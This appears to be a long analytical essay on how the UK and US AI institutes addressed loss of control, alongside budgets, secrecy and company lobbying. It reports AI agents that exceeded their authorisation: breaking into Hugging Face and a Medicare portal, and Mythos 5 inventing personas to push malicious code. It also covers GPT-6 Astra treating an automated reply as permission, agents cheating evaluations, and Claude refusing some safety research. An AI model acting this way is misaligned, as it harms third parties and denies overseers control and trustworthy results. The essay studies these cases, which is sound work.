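The Autonomous Systems team studied whether a model could get around the restrictions people placed on it, and whether it would be inclined to. It borrowed methods from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers start with a disaster and work backwards to the faults that would have to precede it. The Control team assumed that a model's goals might be wrong and looked for ways to prevent harm anyway, such as having another model monitor it. It focused on AI systems working inside AI companies, where they might have access to sensitive code. The institute thought the companies had only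 minimal safeguards of this kind. The Alignment team wanted models that would not attempt harm at all. It began with honesty, because a dishonest model could hide what its overseers most needed to know.

The Control team also planned to find out which lessons from guarding against human threats would apply to AI agents. The security approach helped here because its safeguards work whether an agent intends harm or makes a mistake.

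Kyle's letter had left it unclear whether the institute would study people gradually handing decisions to AI. The agenda partly settles this by describing a new team on societal resilience, which would track "widespread human overreliance on AI systems" among other large-scale risks. The team planned to use interviews, case studies and data on how businesses use AI, and to report its findings to policymakers.

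In February 2026 the institute also announced 60 grants for outside alignment research through its Alignment Project, whose total funding had reached £27 million. Partners contribute to the fund, so the government itself spent less than that. If all the money went to these first projects, each would receive £450,000 on average, nearly as much as the whole Fairness Innovation Challenge gave out for work on bias.

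### Ability and inclination

Until the summer of 2026, the institute's tests suggested that AI systems were becoming better able to escape human control, but gave little sign that the systems would try.

One fear is that a system might copy itself onto other computers, where its operators could not switch it off. The institute identified the smaller abilities a model would need to do this and wrote 50 tasks to test them. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success on simplified self-replication tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

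The rise is steep, but 60% is not the chance that a model would actually replicate itself. If replication took five steps and a model managed each one 60% of the time, independently, it would complete all five about 8% of the time, though a model that could retry its failures would do better. The institute had also simplified the tasks and told the models to do them. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that the institute saw early signs of such abilities only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model it tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

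*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested inclination more directly by having four frontier models act as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and looking for attempts to sabotage safety research. The researchers found no confirmed attempts. Two of the models, both versions of Anthropic's Claude, often refused to help with some of the research, which hinders a laboratory's work but is much easier to notice than sabotage.

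The institute knew that a model might pass such a test only because it recognised the test. Its agenda included several kinds of "sandbagging", in which a model hides an ability or deliberately does badly on a test. In December 2025 the institute published a comparison of ten ways to detect sandbagging.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

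Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, so by the engineers' definitions it was a safety problem for OpenAI. For Hugging Face it was a security problem, because its staff had to find the intruders, shut them out and work out what they had seen, as they would have done with human criminals. The incident therefore made loss of control look like a security matter. Qi and colleagues had needed a hypothetical case to explain the danger in 2024, but by August 2026 there was a real one.

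Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files.

The Anthropic incidents look more like accidents than rebellions. Anthropic explained that testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid. Any damage is still real, though, and the next model might do more under the same false belief.

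Later tests showed how much damage a model could do if it used its skills without permission. On 1 December 2026 the British institute reported tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The testers told each model to gain administrative control of the network's research systems. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

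The test conditions favored the models. The institute had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than intended. The network was also much simpler than most companies' networks. Because the models were following instructions, the test showed only what they could do, not whether they would do it without being told. But the same skills would be useful to a criminal directing a model and to a model acting without instructions, which is a good reason for one institute to study both.

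The incidents probably did less to draw attention to the other forms of loss of control. The victim of a break-in complains, but there is no obvious victim when a model quietly undermines safety research or when staff at a benefits office forget how to decide claims.

### The British institute's own incident

On 28 July 2026 the security team at the British institute, AISI, noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. The institute stopped the tests within an hour and published its *Incident Report* (2026) on 4 August.

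The institute had been comparing two simulated networks. It ran seven models on them a total of 122 times, asking the agents to solve a hacking challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. It gave them internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see what the models could do at their best. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

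Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in the same run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to argue for it, but the project's real maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files to real people. One agent left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. According to Scientific American, the institute had never seen a clearer example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

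The institute did 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the Mythos runs, about 21%, and in about 3% of the Sol runs. But the 19 actions were far from independent, because most belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents built on what earlier ones had left. The 21% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave elsewhere.

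The setup also encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended limits. OpenAI pointed out that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were allowed to do on the open internet. The institute was unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. Mistaken instructions do not explain all of the misbehaviour, because in some of the runs where it occurred, the agent had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

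The agents used a route that the testers had left open. None of them broke out of the institute's sandbox, the closed environment that protects its other systems, or tried to. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls what the agents did "genie behavior", presumably after the genie in stories who grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have accepted.

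The episode was embarrassing for an institute that studies loss of control. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but nobody noticed for three days because the institute had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. It admitted that it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner as the models improved. It promised to monitor tests live, limit internet access more tightly and check the tasks more carefully.

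Security staff caught the problem and stopped it, using general monitoring that would also have picked up a human intruder. But the causes, unlike those of a human intrusion, included a badly specified task, missing instructions and an agent that kept pursuing its goal after a sensible person would have stopped. The institute's follow-up of 23 October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, used the AI safety term "alignment" to explain what had gone wrong, although the institute has "security" in its name.

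Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) placed the report in a growing series of such disclosures. The institute saw a "shift in the risk landscape", in which harm could now come from capable agents that exceeded their authority inside a research organisation, as well as from people who misused public models. When the government renamed the institute 18 months earlier, every example in its press release was of misuse.

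### A simulated attack by GPT-6 Astra

The institute next tried to measure the behaviour without endangering anyone. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, testers put the model in a simulation with imitation internet targets that had no connection to the real ones. As in July, they switched off the filters against cyber misuse. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that they gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. They then watched whether it would attack targets outside the test's limits.

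GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. After the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack, according to Help Net Security.

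The model often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that probably nobody had read the question. Asking is better than not asking, but it only works as a check if someone is there to refuse.

Astra completed attacks nearly five times as often as its predecessor. This difference may reflect greater skill as well as greater willingness to misbehave, because a more skilful model will finish more of the attacks it starts. The institute also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often than the older models, so skill does not explain the whole difference.

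The institute considered "simulation awareness" the main limitation. Astra may have noticed that the targets were not real, which could have made it behave better in order to pass a suspected test, or worse because it believed nobody could get hurt. The figures are also weak evidence about ordinary use, because the testers based the scenario on known incidents and ran it without the usual filters. The institute thought the model might try the same thing outside a simulation. It added that nobody yet had a good way to find kinds of failure that earlier models had not shown.

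Kyle's claim of continuity therefore holds for loss of control, whatever happened to the work on bias. The AI Security Institute's research questions now include how people can control AI systems "even if they are somewhat misaligned". However, its strongest evidence so far comes from hacking tests, a natural starting point for a security institute.

### What the American centre did

The American centre was never instructed to work on loss of control. None of its six tasks under either new name concerns the subject, and the list mentions covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems. It therefore matters whether the centre worked on loss of control anyway. An institute's work can differ from its stated purpose, as when Kelly's institute concentrated on misuse although its name suggested a much broader scope.

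Most of what the centre published fits the list closely. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of cyber and chemical-biological capabilities, and a joint search for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The centre found two new vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using, and its demonstration attack worked about half the time. This work was useful, but it dealt with an attacker taking control of an agent, and the July incidents involved no attacker. That same month, the centre and the British institute jointly assessed a model called Kimi K3, and the preliminary result they published was about its cyber capabilities.

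The centre addressed agents more directly on 17 February 2026, in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. It noted that agents could now work on their own for hours, writing code, managing email and shopping. The initiative has three parts:

- helping industry to develop standards for agents, and supporting American leadership in the international bodies that set them
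- encouraging open-source protocols through which agents can work together
- research on the security and identity of agents.

The main worry in the announcement is that people will be slow to adopt agents that they don't trust or that don't work with other systems. It does not mention agents that act against their operators' wishes, but research on agent identity could still help with loss of control. If every agent has its own identity and limited permissions, its operator can see what it did and revoke its access. Such a system would have helped less with Mythos 5, which invented false identities on a public website, unless the website had also required proof of who was behind each account.

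The centre came closest to addressing loss of control in its post *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. An agent cheats when it gets a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend, which is a small example of a system pursuing the wrong goal. NIST introduces cheating as a measurement problem, because developers, users and independent evaluators rely on tests to compare models and cheating makes the comparison worthless.

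The British institute reported on 21 July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability. Within a week, Mythos 5 was trying to deceive real people to complete one of the institute's tests. The American centre may thus have been studying one of the causes of loss of control while treating it as a problem with its own measurements.

NIST has also worked on monitoring AI systems after their release. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, considers this the right direction. Its paper *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release are necessary but cannot be the main means of control, because Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour of an earlier Mythos model only once its staff were using it. The think tank prefers gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to let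 a system continue.

The American centre therefore dropped loss of control from its official tasks but continued some work on it where it overlapped with testing, cyber security or the adoption of agents. It may have done more in private, since it works with intelligence agencies. But it has published nothing comparable to the British programme on control and alignment, and its present instructions do not require its director to work on the subject.

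### The White House accord

The White House instead brought loss of control back into official American language. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the agreement's own title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

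Each company agreed to four layers of control. It would monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the rest. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the monitoring must cover the "capabilities and alignment" of models during both training and deployment. The companies must also make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

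The word "alignment" is new here, since the centre's task list has always covered what a model is capable of, not how it will behave. The mention of training also matters, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done their damage in tests, before any customer was involved. The accord does not name Hugging Face, but its brief wording closely fits the summer's incidents.

Under the accord, the companies are to monitor alignment "around areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, the same three examples the centre gives of demonstrable risks. A model that quietly sabotages safety research fits none of the three, so it is unclear whether a company would have to look for one. The accord begins with a broader promise that the technology will behave as intended, which would cover sabotage. But that promise would not cover a gradual handover to AI, since every system in the benefits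 office may be doing exactly what its managers intended.

Trump and the companies also used the word "safety", which Lutnick had removed from the institute's name 15 months earlier. They wrote of developing technology "safely", of improving "the safety of their systems" and of "a safe future for everyone". Yeni Şafak and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, both put "safety" in their headlines. On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to stop writing "AI".

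The companies promised to *ensure* that their models would not hack in unintended ways, but the British institute had written in 2025 that nobody knew a reliable way to prevent sufficiently capable systems from bypassing safeguards. In MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio argued that the accord should focus more on what happens after an agency starts using an AI system, including how to contain a failure, because AI systems will certainly make mistakes.

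The accord is voluntary, and none of its four layers requires a company to involve the renamed centre. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The companies will meet to set standards and best practices, and the accord says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. For now, the American government has asked six companies to watch for loss of control but has not assigned its own testing centre to check that they do.

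## Who controls the test results

Some critics of the security vocabulary worry less about which risks governments study than about who studies them. They expect that if AI risk is a national security matter, security agencies will replace civilian scientists and the public will no longer learn what the tests found. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal think tank, makes a version of this argument in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. He thinks the Trump administration is presenting model safety as a subject that needs secrecy and executive discretion. American events in 2026 mostly support him, but the British institute still publishes despite having "security" in its name.

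### The order of 2 June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which never uses the word "safety". The order promises rapid deployment of "the best and most secure technology", but the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, promises "the best and safest tech".

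Much of the order is about defending government computers. The section on frontier models gave three bodies 60 days to set up a testing scheme: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had two jobs:

- to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", a decision that belongs to the director of the NSA
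- to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help to choose those partners.

The order does not mention the American centre. It mentions NIST, the centre's parent agency, once, among the bodies that the three agencies must consult. NIST is not on the list of those the NSA director consults about the threshold.

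The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention telling the public. It also rules out compulsory licensing. *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, an article on the German technology site heise online, doubted that companies would feel free to refuse and called them "voluntold".

There are good reasons to keep such a benchmark secret. Developers who knew the tasks could train their models to pass, and attackers could learn which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous. But an agency can publish the scores without revealing the tasks.

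The classification also affected who could be in charge. The centre's instructions were to lead *unclassified* tests, so it could not lead a classified benchmark without new instructions. Here the critics are right that treating the risk as a security matter made secrecy seem natural, and that secrecy favoured the agencies that already worked in secret.

The framework has been secret too. The administration met its deadline at the start of August, according to an Axios report cited in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, but did not say what the framework contained or who had seen it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Gold's (2026) *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* reported the same on 6 October, when two Democratic senators were asking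 how much the industry had influenced it.

### The reported halt and the July assessments

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The report, which the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the officials included Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, and that the halt would last while the government implemented the order. The centre was still testing models internally.

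The newspaper found other signs that the centre was losing influence. The White House had just published a national security memo whose section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not the centre. In May, the White House had made the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

The centre's own website complicates the story, because it lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that did not come out until after the reported halt. CAISI (2026) gives the dates for that assessment, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives those for a second one:

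| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring | The centre publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| The following week | The Wall Street Journal reports the halt |
| 16 June | The Chinese company Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 |
| 8 July | The centre completes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| 17 July | The centre publishes that assessment |
| 23 July | The centre and the British institute publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI |
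| 12 August | The two institutes update the Kimi K3 assessment |

The centre tested a new model, wrote CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and published the findings nine days after finishing, all before the framework's deadline. The assessment therefore cannot have been an old report released late. Either the halt was shorter or narrower than the newspaper's sources believed, or somebody allowed exceptions.

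On 8 November AP reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking why in August. In late November the only assessment under "News and Updates" on the centre's page at NIST was still the one of GLM-5.2. The page is incomplete, since it omits the joint report on Kimi K3, but nothing on it suggests that publication had resumed. The timing is odd if officials only wanted quiet while they implemented the order, because the centre published while the agencies were designing the framework and apparently stopped once they had finished.

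Both July reports were also about Chinese models, as were CAISI's earlier evaluations of DeepSeek's models and, in November 2025, of Kimi K2 Thinking. When NIST listed the centre's publications in early June 2026, the only tests of particular American models were the joint ones with Britain from 2024. The public had therefore stopped getting American reports on American models well before anybody ordered a halt, and the gap began while the institute still had "safety" in its name.

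American models appear in the newer reports for comparison. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, the centre measured how far DeepSeek lagged behind them. The GLM-5.2 report compares that model's cyber capabilities with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The Kimi K3 report does not name the American models it uses. It says that on a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached 28.5.

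Even so, UK AISI and CAISI told the public that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July, so people who defend company networks had a few days' warning, which they would not have had if the results had gone only to security agencies.

### Directors and reporting lines

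The centre had meanwhile lost two directors. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July analysis in the AI policy publication Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no explanation for his departure. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre temporarily. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

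In October the White House moved to take more direct control of the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior officials would leave the centre for the White House and work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made.

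AP then reported in November, citing two anonymous former government officials, that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The sources may have been describing the October plan or a looser version of it. Critics told AP that the centre's findings might be politicised by the White House or softened to please the industry.

These changes only partly support the claim about security agencies. The NSA gained the power to set the threshold for covered models, and Cairncross is responsible for cyber security. But Kratsios runs a science office, and both men are White House political appointees, not intelligence officers. The civilian scientists lost at least as much authority to political appointees as to intelligence agencies.

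In the summer of 2026, the government forced Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Transformer described a "war of influence" over the decision among the president's chief of staff, the treasury secretary, the investor David Sacks and several business leaders. Fall's staff seem to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but their results apparently made little difference to the decision.

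Five Democratic senators complained in August about a "black-box" process. According to MeriTalk, they warned that customers who feared losing American models without notice might buy Chinese ones. They argued for openness on the grounds of competitiveness, which was supposed to be the administration's priority.

### What the British institute publishes

The word "security" alone does not seem to explain this outcome. If it did, the British institute would probably have gone quiet first. In May 2026 The Indian Express, republishing a New York Times report, described the institute's close ties to intelligence. Some of its staff came from British intelligence agencies, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

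Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. The British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. It has since published results on other American models by name, as well as the report on its own agents' misbehaviour in July.

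The newspaper's account of a day at the institute shows how researchers can publish work on dangerous subjects. Four testers bombarded a chatbot with automated questions until it gave them a recipe for making anthrax. Readers learned that the safeguards had failed and roughly how, but not the chatbot's name or the contents of the recipe. The institute reports such failures to the companies, which try to fix them.

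The institute still keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. It also does not see how the companies train their models. Outsiders cannot know whether the unpublished results are more alarming than the published ones. The British example does show that an institute can work with spies and still publish important findings quickly.

### Budgets and staff

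The two institutes are also very different in size. Press comparisons of their budgets vary a good deal, mainly because they count different things:

| When | British institute | American centre | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | About 100 staff; £360 million of government backing in total | About $10 million for the year | The Indian Express |
| July 2026 | Almost six times the centre's funding and over three times its staff | About $15 million for the year | Transformer |
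| November 2026 | About eight times the centre's budget | $10 million a year | AP |

The £360 million covers several years, so it is not directly comparable with the American $10 million. In November the institute had £66 million a year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used in May. That is nearly nine times the $10 million figure and nearly six times Transformer's figure of $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years.

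The staff figures are rougher. If Britain had about 100 people, more than three times as many as the centre, then the centre had at most about 33. But the total and the ratio come from different publications and may be based on different ways of counting.

### Four explanations for what happened in the United States

The most direct evidence is for rivalry between officials. The Hindustan Times article says that some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Others were annoyed with him because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre already did. The White House denied any split and said the entire administration was working closely together, but the coordination problems that one of its officials described in October suggest otherwise.

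The administration's dispute with Anthropic probably explains why Burns lost his job, since some officials thought so at the time. It doesn't explain the rest well, because the reports that officials stopped were about Chinese models, and the announcement that disappeared in May was about three of Anthropic's competitors.

Thin funding did limit the centre's influence. Transformer reported that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. But thin funding is a poor explanation for an order not to publish, because the expensive part of the work is already done by then.

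However, a small office without a legal mandate is easy to push aside. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill that would write the centre into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. An earlier draft of a broader bill would have authorised $100 million, slightly more than Britain spends.

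The arrival of models with strong cyber capabilities best explains the timing. The centre kept publishing for a year after its first renaming, so the new name alone cannot explain the halt. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and Trump signed the order less than two months later. The order's benchmark measured only cyber capabilities. But Mythos alone cannot explain the secrecy, because the British institute tested the same model and published within a week.

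The explanations are reasonably compatible. Mythos made test results valuable to powerful people, who competed to control them, and the centre was too small and had too little legal authority to resist. Security language helped the winners, because Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had argued that security should carry more weight in model evaluations. The British institute faced less of this pressure, perhaps because the companies it tests are mostly American. Its findings might embarrass OpenAI, while American findings might help decide whether the company can release its product.

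### Support from OpenAI and the case for closeness

OpenAI talked with officials about the importance of preserving the centre's power, and in June 2026 it published a policy blueprint calling for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the centre could do sophisticated testing and already had relationships with the leading companies.

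OpenAI had an interest in being tested by a civilian office that depends on voluntary agreements. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might have to change their release plans if security officials judged a model too risky. Sacks warned that overzealous testing would slow deployment whoever was in charge. Still, OpenAI could be right about the centre's expertise. Transformer also rated the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher whose title was still head of AI safety a year after the renaming.

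Some people think that working more closely with the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, according to AP. The decision on Mythos and Fable gives them a reasonable argument, since good test results are of little use if the people making the decision haven't read them. Closeness to government also did not stop the British institute from publishing while Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was advising the prime minister on AI.

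But the American centre would move closer to a White House that removed one of its directors within days and reportedly told it to stop publishing. The centre's staff would have good reason to be careful with an unwelcome result, particularly about a model from a company the president favours. If the new arrangement leaves them independent, they could show it most easily by publishing an assessment of an American model.

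## How company language changed

In March 2025, three months before the American institute dropped "safety" from its name, the largest American AI companies told the White House what they wanted from its new AI policy. They wrote mostly about national security, China and economic growth, and hardly used the word "safety". They can't have been copying the institute's new name, but the administration had already told them what it wanted to read.

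### Writing to the White House

On 6 February 2025, the White House science office asked for comments on an AI plan. According to NITRD, a federal computing research programme that helped publish the request, the plan would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and stop "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. Five days later, Vance gave his speech in Paris.

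The companies responded by echoing the Trump administration's language. OpenAI (2025) put a sentence from Trump's January order at the top of its submission and quoted Vance in the first paragraph. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) used Vance's phrase about catching "lightning in a bottle".

OpenAI began by warning that the Chinese Communist Party could force DeepSeek, which had released its R1 model earlier that year, to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that this made them risky to use in critical infrastructure. It also raised concerns about DeepSeek users' data and about how readily DeepSeek's models explained identity fraud and intellectual property theft. OpenAI mentioned cyber-attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons only later, in a list of things the government could help companies with,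 which also included Chinese economic espionage.

Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and often ignored the costs of bad regulation, though it accepted that bad actors could misuse AI. It wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to lead voluntary tests, and thought government testing was most valuable where officials know things that companies don't, as with weapons and cyber-attacks.

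Anthropic (2025) sounded more worried than either. It began with dangerous capabilities, first biological weapons and then cyber-attacks. It reported that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, and that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about weaponizing biology, even when the questioner was obviously malicious. It then discussed chip exports and spies who might steal models from American laboratories.

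Anthropic ended its recommendations on laboratory security by asking for a study of how to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models". This is the closest its national security argument comes to mentioning loss of control. OpenAI and Google did not list loss of control as a risk, and neither mentioned bias or discrimination.

In *America crafts an AI action plan*, the technology newsletter Platformer counted the word "safety" in the submissions from these three companies and Meta. It found one use each by OpenAI and Google and none by Meta, while Anthropic used the word only in connection with the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI's submission actually contains the word three times, once in the institute's name and twice in the phrase "safety and security", but this is still far less often than "national security", which appears about 20 times.

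Google used the word "safety" only once, when it asked NIST to research "safety benchmarks and mitigations (like tamper-proofing)". Its example, tamper-proofing, keeps attackers out, so it counts as security work under the engineers' definitions.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a joint non-profit supported by AI developers, used similar language. It told the White House that it promoted the "secure development and deployment" of frontier systems and helped to manage "national security and public safety risks". The British institute was using almost the same pair of terms in autumn 2026.

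### Meta had argued from security before

One round of submissions shows how companies wrote to this administration, but not how much their language had changed. Meta is the easiest company to compare over time because it had answered a similar request from the Biden administration a year earlier.

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, was preparing a report on AI models that anyone can download. Meta (2024) told the agency that leadership in open-source AI would underpin American economic, foreign policy and national security interests. The company also argued that openness led to "better, safer products", faster innovation and a larger market.

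Eight months later, still under Biden, Meta promoted the use of its Llama models by American national security agencies. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), the company hoped that Llama would help establish American standards in "the global race for AI leadership" and said it wanted to support America's "safety, security and economic prosperity".

In March 2025 Meta told Trump's officials that America needed open models to "win the AI race against China", according to Platformer. It mainly feared that export controls on such models would let companies like DeepSeek set the standard for everybody else.

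Under both presidents, Meta argued that open models are good for America's security, so the government should leave them alone. The word "safety" had disappeared from its argument by 2025, if Platformer's count is right, although a search for that word would have missed "safer". Meta had less to change than a company that had built its reputation on caution.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have changed their language more. Finding out would require comparing their 2025 submissions with what they told the Biden administration about the same subjects.

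### What the companies wanted

The companies cited national security to support requests that had little to do with preventing harm from AI, including some that were plainly commercial.

| Company | What it wanted in March 2025 | The argument from security or competition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Freedom to train models on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use the works anyway, and America would lose the race |
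| OpenAI | Protection from state AI laws | The laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones |
| Google | No broad duty to disclose how models work | The details could show adversaries how to get around safeguards |
| Meta | No export controls on open models | Chinese companies would set the world's standard |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | Adversaries would develop powerful AI more slowly |
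| Anthropic | A government able to test any powerful model | Officials would see threats before they materialised |

OpenAI's request about copyright is the oddest, because writers who want payment for the use of their books do not threaten security in the ordinary sense. OpenAI called fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying, "a matter of national security". It said that if Chinese developers had unrestricted data and American ones did not, the race was "effectively over". Platformer called it absurd to think America would lose immediately because its companies had to pay for licences.

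OpenAI did not want more rules about security either. It proposed that companies that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government should get protection from state regulation of "frontier model security", and gave a Californian bill as an example.

Anthropic used the same vocabulary for nearly the opposite purpose. It wrote that if evidence showed critical risks to national security, developers like itself "should be required" to test for them. It also asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on its agreements with companies. Platformer's columnist, whose boyfriend works at Anthropic, compared this approach to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter. The administration renamed the institute but kept its testing.

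The government may also have taken some of its language from the companies. Carvão and colleagues noted that Lutnick's "primary point of contact" resembles OpenAI's "front door", and there are other similarities. OpenAI wanted the reimagined institute to compare American AI with that of adversaries and to check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". Lutnick gave CAISI both tasks that June, in much the same words. Google had asked officials to resist foreign rules that held back American AI companies, and Lutnick gave the centre a similar task.

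Similar wording doesn't prove that Lutnick copied anybody. Vance had complained about European rules a month before Google did, and worries about Chinese backdoors were common in Washington. But companies didn't simply follow governments in changing their vocabulary.

### OpenAI's missing "safely"

OpenAI's tax returns allow a fairer comparison because American charities must answer the same question every year, briefly describing their mission on a public form. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, collected OpenAI's answers from 2016 to 2024. He points out that the wording has some legal weight, because the tax authority can use it to judge whether an organisation is keeping to its mission and still deserves its tax exemption.

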